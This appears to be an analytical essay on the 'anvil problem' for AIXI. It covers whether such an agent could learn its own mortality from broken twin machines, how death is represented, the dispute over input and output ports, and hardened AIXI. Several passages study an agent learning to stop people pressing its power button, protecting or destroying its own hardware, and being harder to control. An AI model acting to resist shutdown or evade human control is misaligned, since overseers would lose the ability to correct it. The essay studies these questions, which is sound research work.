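The shared law would then have a weight of one third instead of 0.43. Further matches would gradually eliminate the separate source, but the shared law could never rise above one half, because it started with the same weight as the late exception and the agent can't observe anything that distinguishes the two while its hardware works. Only the anvil experiment would distinguish them, and if the shared law is true, the agent would not survive to observe the result.

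The agent's own survival can also count against the shared law. If machines stop only when something crushes them, a day when nothing does is no evidence either way. But suppose that under the shared law every machine also has a 1% chance of burning out each day, while under the exemption this agent never burns out. The agent then has a 37% chance of lasting 100 days under the shared law and a 100% chance under the exemption, so surviving that long lowers the shared law's weight from 0.20 to 0.08. This kind of evidence can only lower the weight, since the agent could never record its own burnout.

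Martin and colleagues proved similarly that as AIXI goes on surviving, its estimate of the chance of dying at the next step approaches zero, whatever the true chance is. They also showed by example that the estimate can stay high for actions AIXI does not take. An AIXI that had run for years without an accident might therefore stop expecting to burn out but still expect that an anvil would kill it.

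### One agent in many machines

The commenter itaibn0 suggested a case in which the machines that break are the agent's own. A single AIXI runs on several machines that share all their data, each in a different place. Whenever a machine is destroyed, the agent finds that it can no longer see or act there. itaibn0 asked Bensinger whether such an agent would really behave irrationally about the destruction of all its machines.

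As itaibn0 explained later in the thread, the agent's input would be the readings from every machine joined together, with some kind of blank for any that had stopped working. The agent would therefore see the effects of destruction in its own input, without needing a jack. After nine of the ten machines had been destroyed, nine parts of its input would be blank, and it could predict what losing the tenth would do.

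These losses can also change how likely the agent thinks an exemption is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it gives a weight of 0.2 to the hypothesis that any machine goes dark when destroyed. It gives the other 0.8 to the hypothesis that one of its ten machines, it has no idea which, is its true home and would keep sending percepts even after being crushed. Nine machines then break and go dark. This was certain under the first hypothesis but had only a one in ten chance under the second, because the exempt machine would have to be the one left. The weight on the first hypothesis therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.71. Ten broken twins could not change the weight because the exemption there was always for the observer, whereas here it could have applied to any of the machines. An agent that instead believed its last machine would be exempt, whichever that turned out to be, would again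 learn nothing from the first nine.

Another commenter, lmm, accepted that the agent would learn that destroying a certain building in New York made New York go black and its equipment there stop moving, but asked why it should care, since it would still have to infer "my goals are less likely to be fulfilled" from "I will receive blank input from this place". lmm also thought the agent would have no way to treat its own machines differently from an ally that happened to be helping it.

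itaibn0 replied that lmm had already supplied the answer by suggesting that the agent might notice its goals were easier to achieve in cities where the building still stood. If losing machines did not make its goals any harder to achieve, even an agent that understood it was part of the world would have no particular reason to protect them. An ally is something that behaves in ways that benefit the agent, whereas the actions of the agent's own machines match its output signal, which gives it much finer control over them. And if an ally always passed on true information and did whatever the agent asked, itaibn0 thought the agent should treat it just like a part of itself. KnaveOfAllTrades, who had also begun to doubt the anvil argument, pointed out that a train that brakes automatically at high speed protects itself without any sense of self.

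For AIXI, whose only goal is reward, the losses could show up in the reward. If each machine brings in one unit of reward a day, the daily total falls from ten to nine to eight as the machines break, and the obvious prediction is that it will be zero after the last one breaks. Xia uses a similar sequence, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, to argue that a Solomonoff predictor can come to expect an endless run of zeros. Bensinger grants this but objects that an agent's experiences just before it jumps off a cliff would look nothing like such a tidy countdown. However, an agent that had lost its machines one at a time might have experiences very much like it.

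itaibn0 claimed only that AIXI could deal sensibly with the destruction of its machines, and allowed that it might still behave irrationally about other changes to itself, such as cutting the cables between them. Without the cables, the agent would split into several agents, and itaibn0 left that case out because it was unclear how they could learn to behave sensibly. Each would have a single machine and would see the others only from the outside, as twins.

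## Whether the agent can express its own end

The calculations about broken twins assumed that the agent has a hypothesis in which its own percepts stop. Bensinger denies that AIXI has one. If he is right, AIXI could not learn that it is mortal from watching any number of twins break.

His invented opponent Xia proposes several ways of writing "my experience stops" in terms that a Cartesian agent could use.

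### A symbol for death

The agent's hypotheses normally output 0s and 1s, and Xia proposes letting them also output a 2, meaning DEATH. Bensinger answers that the label makes no difference, because AIXI would predict a 2 like any other symbol and then go on to predict 0s and 1s after it. Xia therefore adds that the designer should delete every hypothesis in which anything except DEATH follows DEATH. In that case, Xia says, one might as well allow programs that halt, since a halted program resembles a body that has stopped producing experiences.

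Bensinger objects that both ideas require extra bits. A machine that can output 0, output 1 or halt is more complicated than one that can only output 0 or 1, and an agent that is still running has never seen its own stream halt. Whatever the agent has experienced, he argues, the shortest program that reproduces those experiences will not contain a rule for stopping that has never applied. A program that outputs the same history followed by DEATH forever will also be longer than at least one program that outputs the same history and then continues in the same way. This claim is weaker than saying that AIXI cannot conceive of death, since AIXI can still consider the hypothesis but will find it improbable.

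Bensinger also doubts that a halting program would describe a world without AIXI. He told a reader that it would be closer to a prediction that everything, including AIXI, comes to an end. A commenter who works as a Bayesian statistician disagreed, arguing that although the agent predicts only its inputs, the programs that make those predictions can model a whole universe, including times when the agent is not in it.

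A program can end an agent's stream of observations without ever halting. For example, it could simulate a room full of machines and output only the camera images from one of them. After an anvil crushes that machine, the program could keep simulating the room forever without outputting anything more.

### Endless zeros and long gaps

A stream could also go blank instead of stopping, as in Xia's countdown, which goes from 4 to 2 and then to zeros forever. Bensinger replies that going from 2 to 0 is a very mild change, while for a Cartesian agent, predicting the end of its stream is more like predicting that the next item in a list of numbers will be PINEAPPLE. He adds that in the agent's actual past, every run of zeros has eventually been followed by a 1 and every punishment has ended, so it has little reason to expect permanent zeros after jumping off a cliff.

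He compares this to repeatedly getting cut and burned in implausible ways while trying to make toast. You would still not conclude that the universe will cease to exist if you try again. The comparison is fair for an agent that has only its own history to go on, but it leaves out other people. If you had watched ten neighbours suffer the same odd injuries and then die as the toast popped up, you would stop using the toaster.

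Xia also suggests two ways to change the rewards the agent expects. The first is to delete every hypothesis in which good rewards continue after clear signs of imminent death. Bensinger points out that someone would then have to list in advance every sequence of camera pixels that might precede a death. Xia's other proposal is to start the agent in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if its body is destroyed. Bensinger thinks the effects of this false belief would spread. If the agent is too frightened ever to test the belief, the fear may also deter it from other things. If it does run tests, it may work out that people put it in the hell chamber for a while and that this has nothing to do with an anvil destroying its body.

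A commenter proposed that the agent could represent its end as a gap in time. It would learn that whenever its power fails, its experience jumps forward to the moment when the power returns. If it were crushed, it would expect nobody to repair it before the universe ended, millions of years later. An advantage is that a machine can learn about gaps from its own life, as a patient does from an anaesthetic. It could then learn how long a gap to expect by watching its twins, because those that are switched off come back on and those that are crushed do not.

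### Counting the bits

Bensinger's argument about length works well for an agent that knows nothing about crushed machines. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule for stopping adds 20 bits to a program. The program without the rule then starts with about a million times as much weight, and nothing the agent has seen in its laboratory reduces that advantage.

This changes once the agent has watched anvils fall on its twins and has read their inputs through a jack. Every remaining candidate program has to reproduce those readings, and the shortest way to do so is with a rule about what crushing does to machines of this build. If a program also takes the agent's own percepts from one of these machines, the rule already covers the agent. An exception would need extra code to pick out one machine and specify what its camera keeps reporting after it is crushed. If that code takes 20 bits, the program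 in which the agent's normal percepts end now gets about a million times as much weight as the one with the exception.

However, a program could instead generate the agent's percepts by drawing the room as seen from a point in space, as a video game does. The view would then not depend on any machine, so it would continue after an anvil flattened any of them, without the program needing an exception. Connecting the view to a machine would make the program longer. If the connection takes 40 bits, Bensinger's conclusion still holds, and seeing more twins break will not change it, because the programs with and without the connection predict those breakages equally well.

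A disturbance in the agent's own stream, such as the blurring of its picture when the power dips, can change this. A program that reads the picture from the machine can derive the blur from the voltage, while one that draws a free-floating view has to list every blur separately. If each blur takes 8 bits to list, five blurs offset the 40 bits that the connection to the machine adds. After ten, the connected program is 40 bits shorter, which makes it about a trillion times as probable. The free-floating program could also read the voltage from the machine, but it would then need much of the same connection.

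So the hypothesis that things carry on is not always the shorter one. The rule the agent learns from a jack still predicts static or a row of zeros rather than silence. But it at least answers the PINEAPPLE objection, because the agent has seen the change happen many times and the crushed twins' zeros were never followed by a 1.

All these counts depend on the programming language. In a language where a program stops when it runs out of instructions, "print 0110" is shorter than "print 0110 and then print zeros forever", so continuing takes a longer program than stopping. For Solomonoff's predictor, mathematicians have proved that the choice of universal machine changes the error bounds only by a constant. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) point out that no such theorem is known for AIXI, and describe some choices of machine that make AIXI misbehave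 drastically. An argument that depends on 20 bits is therefore weak without a specified universal machine.

### Probability that goes missing

Bensinger and Xia discuss halting programs as something a designer would have to add. But a later commenter on Bensinger's essay pointed out that standard AIXI already considers histories that end, because some programs loop forever without producing more output. The commenter saw no reason such a program could not sometimes be the most plausible hypothesis.

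These programs are there because nobody can remove them. No algorithm can tell in general which programs will keep producing output, so AIXI's hypothesis class consists of semimeasures, which are assignments of probability that may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues define the loss of a semimeasure $\nu$, after a history $h$ and an action $a$, as

$$L_\nu(ha)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid ha)$$

where the sum covers every possible next percept $e$. Suppose an AIXI is about to drop the anvil on itself. Hypotheses with a combined weight of 0.9 predict that it will see something next: they give a probability of two thirds to the laboratory as before and one third to a clearer view. The remaining hypotheses, with a weight of 0.1, fall silent. The agent then gives 0.6 to the laboratory and 0.3 to the clearer view, and the loss is 0.1.

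Martin and colleagues argue that this 0.1 can naturally be read as a chance of dying, because the agent is only a rule that turns a history ending in a percept into an action. If no percept arrives, the rule has no input and the cycle stops. The definition can also represent any sequence of death probabilities, since for each sequence there is a semimeasure with exactly those losses.

They also compare it with a death-state, in which the agent receives the same special percept forever. To convert one into the other, they assign the missing probability to a new percept with a reward of zero, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Once this percept appears, it repeats with certainty. They prove that every policy has the same value in both versions, because the added terms all have a reward of zero. If the laboratory brings a reward of 0.5 and the clearer view a reward of 1, the expected reward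 for the next cycle is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.6, and adding 0.1 × 0 leaves it unchanged.

Xia's DEATH symbol, which can be followed only by another DEATH, is a death-state of this kind if its reward is zero. A reward-maximising agent will therefore make the same choices whether its hypotheses contain the symbol, halt, or loop without output, as long as the probabilities are the same. Martin and colleagues conclude that an agent can reason effectively about death without representing it explicitly. This is a good answer to the objection that AIXI has no concept of death, but it leaves open whether the agent's estimate of its probability of death will be close to correct.

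The theorem also suggests how to stop an agent with negative rewards from seeking death. In the earlier example of ten cycles at −0.5 each, the designer could add an explicit death-state and lower its reward by 1 along with the others. Death would then be worth −10 and living −5, so the agent would again leave the anvil alone.

Martin and colleagues suggest that this dependence on the reward range could be useful. An agent with negative rewards might destroy itself as soon as it became competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself until it was dangerous. They admit that a suicidal agent would be a safety risk too.

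### Death or ignorance

A program can stop producing output for reasons unrelated to the agent's destruction. Many of AIXI's hypotheses are in effect random code that gets stuck in a calculation. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write that they know of no strong arguments that the probability lost when programs stop producing output tends to coincide with a chance of death. Hutter also co-wrote the earlier paper that interpreted this loss as a chance of death, so he is partly doubting his own interpretation.

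They discuss two alternatives. The first, which goes back to Solomonoff, is to ignore silent programs and rescale the rest, so that 0.6 and 0.3 become 0.67 and 0.33. An agent that did this would be unable to expect its own end, as Bensinger says. The second is to treat the missing 0.1 as ignorance about what happens next. The probability of the laboratory is then between 0.6 and 0.7, and the probability of the clearer view is between 0.3 and 0.4.

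An agent that represents its uncertainty as ranges of probabilities needs a rule for making decisions. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a kind of average for probabilities that do not add up to one, which here amounts to assuming the worst case within the range. If the lowest possible reward is zero, the worst case is zero reward forever, which is worth the same as death, so the two readings lead to the same behaviour.

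They come apart when zero is not among the possible rewards. In an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous", the agent can play safe each turn for a reward of 1, or take a risk for a reward of 2 with a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Rewards count for half in the first turn, a quarter in the second, and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1. If missing probability means death, always taking the risk is worth

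$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2\cdot\frac{1}{2^t}\cdot\frac{1}{2^t}=\frac{2}{3}$$

and the agent plays safe. If missing probability means ignorance, the worst the agent can imagine after the interaction ends is a reward of 1 every turn, because no reward is lower than that. Taking the risk is then worth 4/3, so the agent takes it.

The table below compares the value of being crushed on each reading, for an agent with ten cycles left that would otherwise receive a moderate reward in each cycle. It includes the static and blank signals that a crushed twin's jack might deliver.

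| What the agent expects | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Rewards from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Life as usual, with no anvil | 5 | −5 |
| Silence, taken as death | 0 | 0 |
| Silence, taken as ignorance | 0 | −10 |
| "No signal", with the lowest reward | 0 | −10 |
| Static, with random rewards | 5 | −5 |

The suicidal behaviour disappears if the agent treats a lack of predictions about what comes next as ignorance and assumes the worst case, because that worst case gets worse when the designer lowers the rewards. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism, and an optimistic agent would treat the same lack of predictions as an opportunity.

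In matheist's proposal, machines learn to avoid anvils by reading the garbage output of broken machines like themselves. This works only if those readings include low rewards, because an agent that expected random rewards after being hit by an anvil would have no reason to prefer continuing to operate normally.

Wyeth and Hutter also let a designer assign a value to every possible history, including those that end early, instead of adding up rewards. The designer could then decide directly how bad it is for a life to be cut short. But an agent would still need a realistic estimate of how likely an early end is, and its own experience tends to lower that estimate.

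### What survival teaches

Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses, one with a 10% chance that its experience ends at each step and one with no such risk. They make the same predictions about everything else. After it has survived 20 steps, the weight on the risky hypothesis is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9^{20}}{0.5\times0.9^{20}+0.5}\approx0.11$$

After 50 steps it is about 0.5%. This happens even if the risky hypothesis is true.

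Martin and colleagues use the same effect to prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk fades as it survives. Every risky environment has a safe version, which makes the same predictions rescaled to add up to 1. The safe version gives at least as much probability to the percept that arrives as the risky one does, and more if there was any risk. Each time the agent survives a danger, weight therefore shifts towards the safe version.

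They call this counterintuitive, but the agent reasons correctly. If 500 agents start in the risky environment and 500 in the safe one, after 20 steps about 61 are left in the risky environment and all 500 in the safe one. A survivor that gives itself an 11% chance of being in the risky environment is right, because about 61 of the 561 survivors are there. But those 61 are in as much danger as before, and they are now less careful.

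Watching others die can partly offset this. Seeing a twin burn out rules out the hypothesis that machines of this build never burn out, however long the agent itself has lasted. It does not rule out the hypothesis that the risk applies to every machine except the agent. If specifying that exception takes 20 extra bits, this hypothesis starts about a million times less probable than the hypothesis that the risk applies to all of them. But each step the agent survives at a 10% risk shifts the balance about 0.15 bits towards the exception, no matter how many twins have burnt out, so the two hypotheses are equally probable after about 132 steps. At a risk of 1% per step, this takes nearly 1,400 steps.

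The anvil is a different kind of danger because it threatens the agent only if the agent drops it. Martin and colleagues give an example with one safe action and another that amounts to jumping off a cliff. An AIXI that always takes the safe action learns nothing about the cliff from surviving, because its experience would be the same whether or not the other action was deadly. For the same reason, if an agent learned to fear anvils from its twins, surviving without dropping one would not weaken that fear.

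The example assumes an AIXI that avoids the cliff from the start. An AIXI that began with a low estimate of the danger and suspected a large reward at the bottom would jump before it could learn anything from others.

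## Whether the agent would act on the lesson: the dispute over input and output ports

Suppose an AIXI has watched its twins break and is now almost certain that its own machine is an ordinary physical object, which an anvil would destroy. It may still drop the anvil, because it chooses between actions by comparing their predicted results, and in some of its hypotheses about the physical world its choices have no results.

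### Wei Dai and Tim Freeman

Wei Dai and Tim Freeman argued about this around 2011 in a LessWrong comment thread on decision theory. Freeman had earlier written a paper on how people could coexist with a superhuman AI. The blogger Peter (2007), in *AI Motivated by Compassion and Respect*, thought the paper's design came close to what people would need if computing power were unlimited. In the thread, Freeman called it "just wrong" to say that AIXI could not properly understand its own body. Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, explained why he disagreed.

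Dai asked what the simplest program that fits AIXI's past actions and observations would look like. Suppose a short program P computes the whole universe, including the robot. AIXI cannot use P directly, because its hypotheses must take actions as input and produce percepts as output. Dai therefore adds two pieces of code. One finds where AIXI's outputs leave its hardware in the simulated universe, and replaces whatever physics would have put there with the action AIXI chose. The other finds where inputs arrive and copies them out as percepts. These places are the output and input ports, and one commenter described the code that finds them as AIXI's version of a bridge hypothesis.

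In the robot, the output port might be the wire from the processor to the arm, and the input port the cable from the camera. The simulated processor still does its calculations, but the added code overwrites the result before it reaches the arm, so the calculations don't affect what the arm does. Dai concluded that AIXI would expect to keep seeing and acting after its body was destroyed, as long as the ports survived.

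Even Dai's agent would have reason to avoid an anvil that would flatten its arm, camera and cables, but it has no reason to protect the processor between them. In a later thread, the commenter Cyan imagined a laser cutter slicing the machine in half between its input wire and its output wire. In a program like Dai's, AIXI's choices would still set the voltage on the output wire after the cut. Tim Tyler, who took part in the discussion with Dai and Freeman, thought it quite plausible that an AIXI with mining claws would dig into its own brain.

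Bensinger considers an agent that believes it does not even need its wires. It might expect to keep affecting this world, or an afterlife, by some other route, and perhaps to lift heavier objects by telepathy once its "clumsy robot body" was out of the way. His invented opponent Xia had suggested that AIXI could learn from a dead motor that its actions achieve less without a working one. This would be good evidence against telepathy, but it would not help with Dai's problem. The motor is beyond the output port, so an agent could learn to protect it and still be willing to use its own processor for spare parts.

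Freeman replied that with enough observation, AIXI would stop needing the ports in its model. If it had studied "the inner workings of other similar machines", the laws of physics, or its own workings, the simplest model would be one in which its outputs came from physics like everything else. A model with ports takes extra code because it has to treat them as exceptions to the laws of physics.

Dai answered that AIXI could not use such a model to choose between actions. A program with no code for inserting AIXI's outputs predicts the same rewards whatever AIXI does. It gives all actions equal value, so it "will play no role in [AIXI's] decisions".

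Freeman eventually said the back-and-forth seemed useless and proposed experiments in Python, which would turn the debate into a programming problem. Dai agreed, but asked him to try not to destroy the world. Freeman does not seem to have published any such experiments.

### A belief that cancels out

A calculation with invented numbers shows the force of Dai's answer. Suppose that dropping the anvil would crack open the processor's casing and release some parts that are worth a little extra reward. AIXI gives a weight of 0.99 to physics alone, with no ports. This hypothesis already settles whether the anvil will fall, so it predicts a total reward of 5 whichever action AIXI considers. The other 0.01 goes to ports that survive the destruction of the processor. In that case dropping the anvil is worth 10 and refraining is worth 8. The expected values are

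$$\text{anvil: }0.99\times5+0.01\times10=5.05$$

$$\text{refrain: }0.99\times5+0.01\times8=5.03$$

and the agent drops the anvil. It is 99% sure that its processor produces its actions, but this belief adds 4.95 to both sides and cancels out. Raising the weight on physics alone to 0.999999 would shrink the difference to two millionths, and the anvil would still win, because AIXI takes the action with the higher value however small the margin.

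Stuart Armstrong's post *Would AIXI protect itself* covers research with Daniel Dewey and Owain Evans. A commenter on the post argued that if AIXI learned a model that fixed the entire history of the universe in advance, its self-model would be good enough for it "to stop caring about its own decisions". An agent that believed only this model would have no basis for choosing. AIXI always keeps some weight on other hypotheses, so in practice its decisions would depend on hypotheses it considers very unlikely.

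A weight of 0.99 is generous to Freeman. A program without ports has to predict AIXI's actions itself, because they affect what AIXI sees next, and a single wrong prediction can rule it out. AIXI is uncomputable, so no program can predict all its actions correctly. Freeman suggested that partial predictions would still help, because a program could use them to encode AIXI's actions more briefly. But AIXI's hypotheses receive its actions as input, so they don't have to encode them.

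Suppose that the code for the ports takes 60 bits, that AIXI always chooses between two actions, and that a program without ports correctly predicts nine choices out of ten. Correcting its mistakes takes about 0.47 bits per choice, or 470 bits after 1,000 choices, so the program with ports ends up about 410 bits shorter. Cyan thought AIXI was fortunate that the data would soon eliminate hypotheses in which its actions have no effect. If a program without ports could simulate the processor exactly, it would need no corrections, and Freeman would be right that it was simpler than the program with ports, though Dai would still be right that AIXI could not use it.

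### Ports that fail with the hardware

In the same exchange, Freeman also suggested that an AI that managed to destroy itself would expect its outputs to be disconnected from the world and to have no further consequences. Dai's objection does not apply to this suggestion. On this hypothesis, AIXI's choices affect the world for as long as its processor works, and the choice to drop the anvil is the last one that does.

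Adding this hypothesis to the example changes the decision. Suppose the hypothesis takes a weight of 0.02 from physics alone, and that rewards stop when the arm stops.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Value of dropping the anvil | Value of refraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics alone | 0.97 | 5 | 5 |
| Ports survive | 0.01 | 10 | 8 |
| Ports fail with the processor | 0.02 | 0 | 8 |
| Expected value | | 4.95 | 5.09 |

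The agent now leaves the anvil alone, although it thinks it very unlikely that its ports will fail. The entry in the table would still be zero if the agent's percepts also stopped and the missing probability counted as death, as Martin and colleagues propose. If a kind supervisor kept rewarding a robot that could no longer move, however, the entry would not be zero, and the agent would have much less reason to mind losing its influence.

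The weight on physics alone cancels out here too. Dropping the anvil gains 2 if the ports survive and loses 8 if they fail, so the agent refrains whenever failing ports have more than a quarter of the weight of surviving ones. In a Solomonoff prior, a program two bits longer has a quarter of the weight. If both hypotheses fit the past equally well, the agent therefore refrains as long as the program with failing ports is less than two bits longer than the one with surviving ports. If the parts in the casing were worth only 0.01, the limit would be between nine and ten bits.

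AIXI can weigh this hypothesis only if its hypothesis class includes it. One of the AIXI specialists who replied anonymously to Bensinger argued that it does. The specialist imagined AIXI running on a "fantastic chip" inside a robot. After step 718, somebody interferes so that choosing one action has the effect of another. For example, AIXI chooses to stretch out its left arm and sees the right arm move. To AIXI, this is an environment in which that command has a different effect after step 718. Its hypothesis class already includes environments with any computable change to its sensors or to the effects of its actions. AIXI cannot understand an uncomputable change, but neither can any computable agent.

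An anvil is an easy case of this because it stops every command from producing movement, and predicting that does not require a model of how AIXI reasons.

The specialist's argument does not establish how much weight AIXI would give the hypothesis. Alex Mennen, who repeated Dai's objection in the later thread with Cyan, conceded that AIXI considers hypotheses in which the universe stops responding to its outputs, but doubted that it would ever find them likely. Some of these hypotheses have to specify the step at which this happens, which takes about 20 bits for a number around a million. A rule that depends on the state of the processor does not need those bits. Mennen also pointed out that before AIXI changes its own hardware, it has no observations from after the change. Observations of its twins' machines could substitute for these if AIXI had a reason to apply them to its own machine.

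### Where the program puts the port

The programs for surviving and failing ports both contain the laws of physics, and both insert AIXI's actions somewhere. Which program is shorter depends on how each specifies where to insert the actions.

A program that works directly from particles and forces needs an address for the output wire, which might take 50 bits. For the port to fail when the processor does, the program also needs a condition such as "only while this processor works", and the laws of physics contain no short expression for a working processor. If the condition takes 30 bits, programs with failing ports get about a billionth of the weight of programs with surviving ones, and the agent will drop the anvil for almost any gain.

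Watching anvils crush twins does not improve these odds directly, because both programs make the same predictions about the twins.

But the agent's twins, robots of the same build as its own, can change how the shortest programs describe machines. Suppose the agent's observations are too patchy to support a simulation of every particle, and a program has to predict ten such robots, including the agent's own. Its best method may be a general description of the build, in which a working processor selects a movement and sends a signal, and the arm moves. To give AIXI control of one robot, the program has to identify that robot among the ten, which takes between three and four bits, and specify which step of the description AIXI's action replaces. If the action replaces the processor's selection, the output port stops working when the processor is crushed, because a crushed processor selects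 nothing. The port keeps working if the action instead replaces the signal in the wire.

Specifying either step should take about the same number of bits, so the two hypotheses get similar weights. With the stakes in the table, this is enough to keep the agent away from the anvil. Observing the twins does not show the agent that its own port will fail, but it lets the agent specify that hypothesis in few bits.

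Freeman treated other machines and the laws of physics as alternative sources of the same lesson, but on this account they work quite differently. An agent that knew physics perfectly but had no use for a general description of robots would still have a port at an arbitrary address. Freeman's remark about similar machines is the stronger part of his case, although the counts here are invented and nobody has calculated the real ones for any particular universal machine.

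### Faults the agent can and cannot notice

Minor faults in the agent's own machine would be better evidence, as with the camera picture that blurs when the power dips. If the ports did not depend on the processor, the arm should respond to commands just as well when the processor overheats. Commands that go missing when it overheats are therefore evidence that the ports would fail if the processor did.

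The reader of Bensinger's essay who imagined AIXI finding a computer whose outputs always matched its own also proposed a deliberate test of this kind. AIXI could make a trivial change to the computer so that their outputs differed when nothing important depended on it, and see which output affected the world. It would not use an anvil for the test, because it would lose a great deal if the computer turned out to matter.

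The difficulty is that the computer is the agent. In the specialist's case, the change alters a signal after the machine has recorded its chosen action. The test then works, because the record reads "left" but the right arm moves, and AIXI learns that the hardware matters. But if the change affects the calculation itself, the processor computes "right", records "right" and moves the right arm, so the record shows nothing unusual.

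*Would AIXI protect itself* describes what this second kind of interference would look like to an agent. Armstrong imagines an AIXI that tries to increase the number of imaginary objects called Grues. A Grue appears when the agent's first output bit is 1, and a Grue disappears when that bit is 0. Someone then presses a button that reverses the agent's decision procedure, so the agent starts outputting 0s. When it looks back at its history, it finds that 1s still created Grues and 0s still destroyed them. Armstrong concludes that the agent would have no reason to stop anyone from pressing the button.

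One commenter objected that any reasonably effective AIXI would notice that the number of Grues tended to fall after someone pressed the button. Armstrong replied that AIXI would already know exactly why the number fell, because it had chosen to output the bit that destroys Grues. It would not know why it had made that choice, and would have no interest in finding out. Another commenter suggested that AIXI might come to model its past self as an entity whose goals depended on a switch, and would then protect the switch. But AIXI's hypotheses receive its actions as input and don't have to predict them, so a program would gain nothing by explaining them.

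Armstrong's agent does better with a power button. When someone presses it, the agent is off for one step, and its clock appears to jump from $n$ to $n+2$. While it is off, nobody protects its Grues, and some decay or get stolen. The agent would learn to prevent people from pressing the button, and might generalise to power surges and hard knocks. Armstrong thinks it would probably end up protecting its own existence without "realising" what it was protecting. But it would never learn to protect its memory from being wiped, because the wipe would also erase its memories of the harm. In *Can AIXI be trained to do anything a human can?*, he describes the favourable cases as those in which the agent can translate harm to itself into harm elsewhere.

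A commenter objected that AIXI maximises a reward signal and cannot care about Grues. The power button could still teach the agent to avoid power cuts if the signal depended on Grues. An agent that receives one unit of reward per Grue each cycle, and loses ten of its 100 Grues while it is off, will receive 90 units per cycle when it returns. If its rewards came back at the old level, it would have no such reason to keep its power on. An agent that had learned to avoid power cuts could extend the lesson to anvils, since it has seen that its twins stay off after being crushed.

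### Ignorance or a bad prior

The anonymous specialist also thought the anvil was an unfair test. An AIXI might drop one on itself before learning that this was bad, but so could any learner, including a human. Mennen agreed that AIXI was not the only agent to have trouble with irreversible mistakes. If taking an action does permanent harm in one environment and not taking it does permanent harm in another, no agent can do well in both without knowing which it is in.

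Bensinger answered a similar defence in the comments on his essay by distinguishing two kinds of mistake. A newborn that has never seen anything dangerous may drop an anvil on its head because it lacks data, while a Cartesian may do so because its prior was wrong from the start, and more data of the same kind may not help. He objected that AIXI makes the second kind of mistake as well as the first.

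The port calculations are a good way to tell these mistakes apart. An agent that has never seen an anvil hit anything is in the newborn's position, but one that has watched a thousand twins go limp and still gives failing ports a billionth of the weight of surviving ones has a problem with its prior. Whether AIXI would still give failing ports so little weight after watching a thousand twins depends on the programming language and on what else it had seen.

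Nate Soares, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was confident that AIXI would get this wrong. He argued that a computable version might notice that the contents of its memory chips matched its reasoning, but would think the code was following the reasoning rather than doing it. It therefore would not believe that changing the chips would change its conclusions, and "wouldn't pay a penny" to stop a cosmic ray from interfering with them. This fairly describes an agent with surviving ports, but it does not show that the agent would settle on those ports.

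Cole Wyeth later remarked that he had never seen anyone argue the anvil problem very rigorously. He wrote that nobody can assume AIXI would learn to protect itself, but "that is not a proof that ...". He suggested that AIXI might work out that its hardware was running something much like AIXI, pursuing the same reward, and might then defend it because their interests coincided. This would help only if the agent thought the hardware's outputs made a difference, and they make none if the ports survive.

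Wyeth was more optimistic about the robot's body than about its brain, since damage to the arm would reduce AIXI's reward. He accepted that the prevailing view, that AIXI would not protect its brain, might well be correct. If so, he expected AIXI would probably destroy itself eventually, once it was clever enough to plan around any pain signals its designers had given it.

The specialist thought a different decision rule might make such an agent easier to control. An "optimistic" version of AIXI judges each action by the most favourable of its plausible hypotheses, and the specialist expected it to be much harder to control than the ordinary version. A "pessimistic" version uses the least favourable. In the table, the optimist compares 10 for dropping the anvil with 8 for refraining, and drops it. The pessimist compares 0 with 5 and refrains. It would refrain however little weight it gave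 to the hypothesis that its ports would fail, as long as it still counted that hypothesis as plausible. It would also turn down many harmless experiments, and the specialist expected that people would have to prod it somewhat before it did anything useful.

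## Learners that treat their own actions as something to be explained

AIXI never has to explain its own actions, which is why Armstrong's agent was indifferent to the button that reversed its choices. Several researchers have kept most of AIXI's mathematics but made the agent treat its own behaviour as evidence about its world. Some of these changes would also let the agent treat broken twins as evidence about itself.

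### Recalculating past choices

AIXI's basic definition covers only histories that AIXI could have produced, so it does not settle what AIXI should do when its record contains actions it would never have chosen. The obvious extension is to accept the record and pick the best action from there. Cole Wyeth compares the resulting agent to someone who watches a friend play a video game badly and then takes over the controller. The friend's mistakes are not evidence about the rules of the game. If electrodes in this agent's processor made it act foolishly for an hour, it would treat those actions the same way.

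*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in its processor and makes it misbehave. An ordinary AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to "just behave properly", because it plans its decisions instead of predicting them.

Wyeth and Hutter devised an alternative that ignores the record of actions. It uses its percepts to work out what it would have chosen at every earlier step. If $\pi$ is AIXI's policy, the recalculated action at step $t$ is

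$$a^*_t=\pi(a^*_1e_1\ldots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1})$$

and the agent continues as AIXI would after a history made of these actions and the real percepts. Wyeth first described it as an off-policy version of AIXI and now calls it "hardened AIXI", after the hardening of electronics against radiation.

The agent can still see what its body did, for instance in a mirror. Suppose it works out that it would have raised its left arm, but the mirror showed the right arm going up. Wyeth's term for the cause of such a mismatch is "action corruption", meaning interference that makes the action carried out differ from the one the agent chose.

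He proved that the off-policy agent copes with this as well as AIXI copes with any other feature of its environment. Let $f$ be a rule that gives the probability of each action the body might carry out, given the action the agent chose and the history so far. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, and let $\mu_f$ be an environment that applies $f$ to every action it receives and otherwise behaves like $\mu$. Then for every sequence of percepts,

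$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu^{f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}(a'_{1:t}\,e_{1:t})=(\mu_f)^{\pi}(a^*_{1:t}\,e_{1:t})$$

The left side is the probability that the off-policy agent receives these percepts in $\mu$ while $f$ interferes with its choices, summed over all the actions its body might have taken. The right side is the probability that an ordinary AIXI, without interference, receives them in $\mu_f$. The two agents therefore earn the same expected reward. If $\mu$ and $f$ are computable, $\mu_f$ is one of AIXI's hypotheses, and AIXI can learn about the interference as it would learn any rule of a game.

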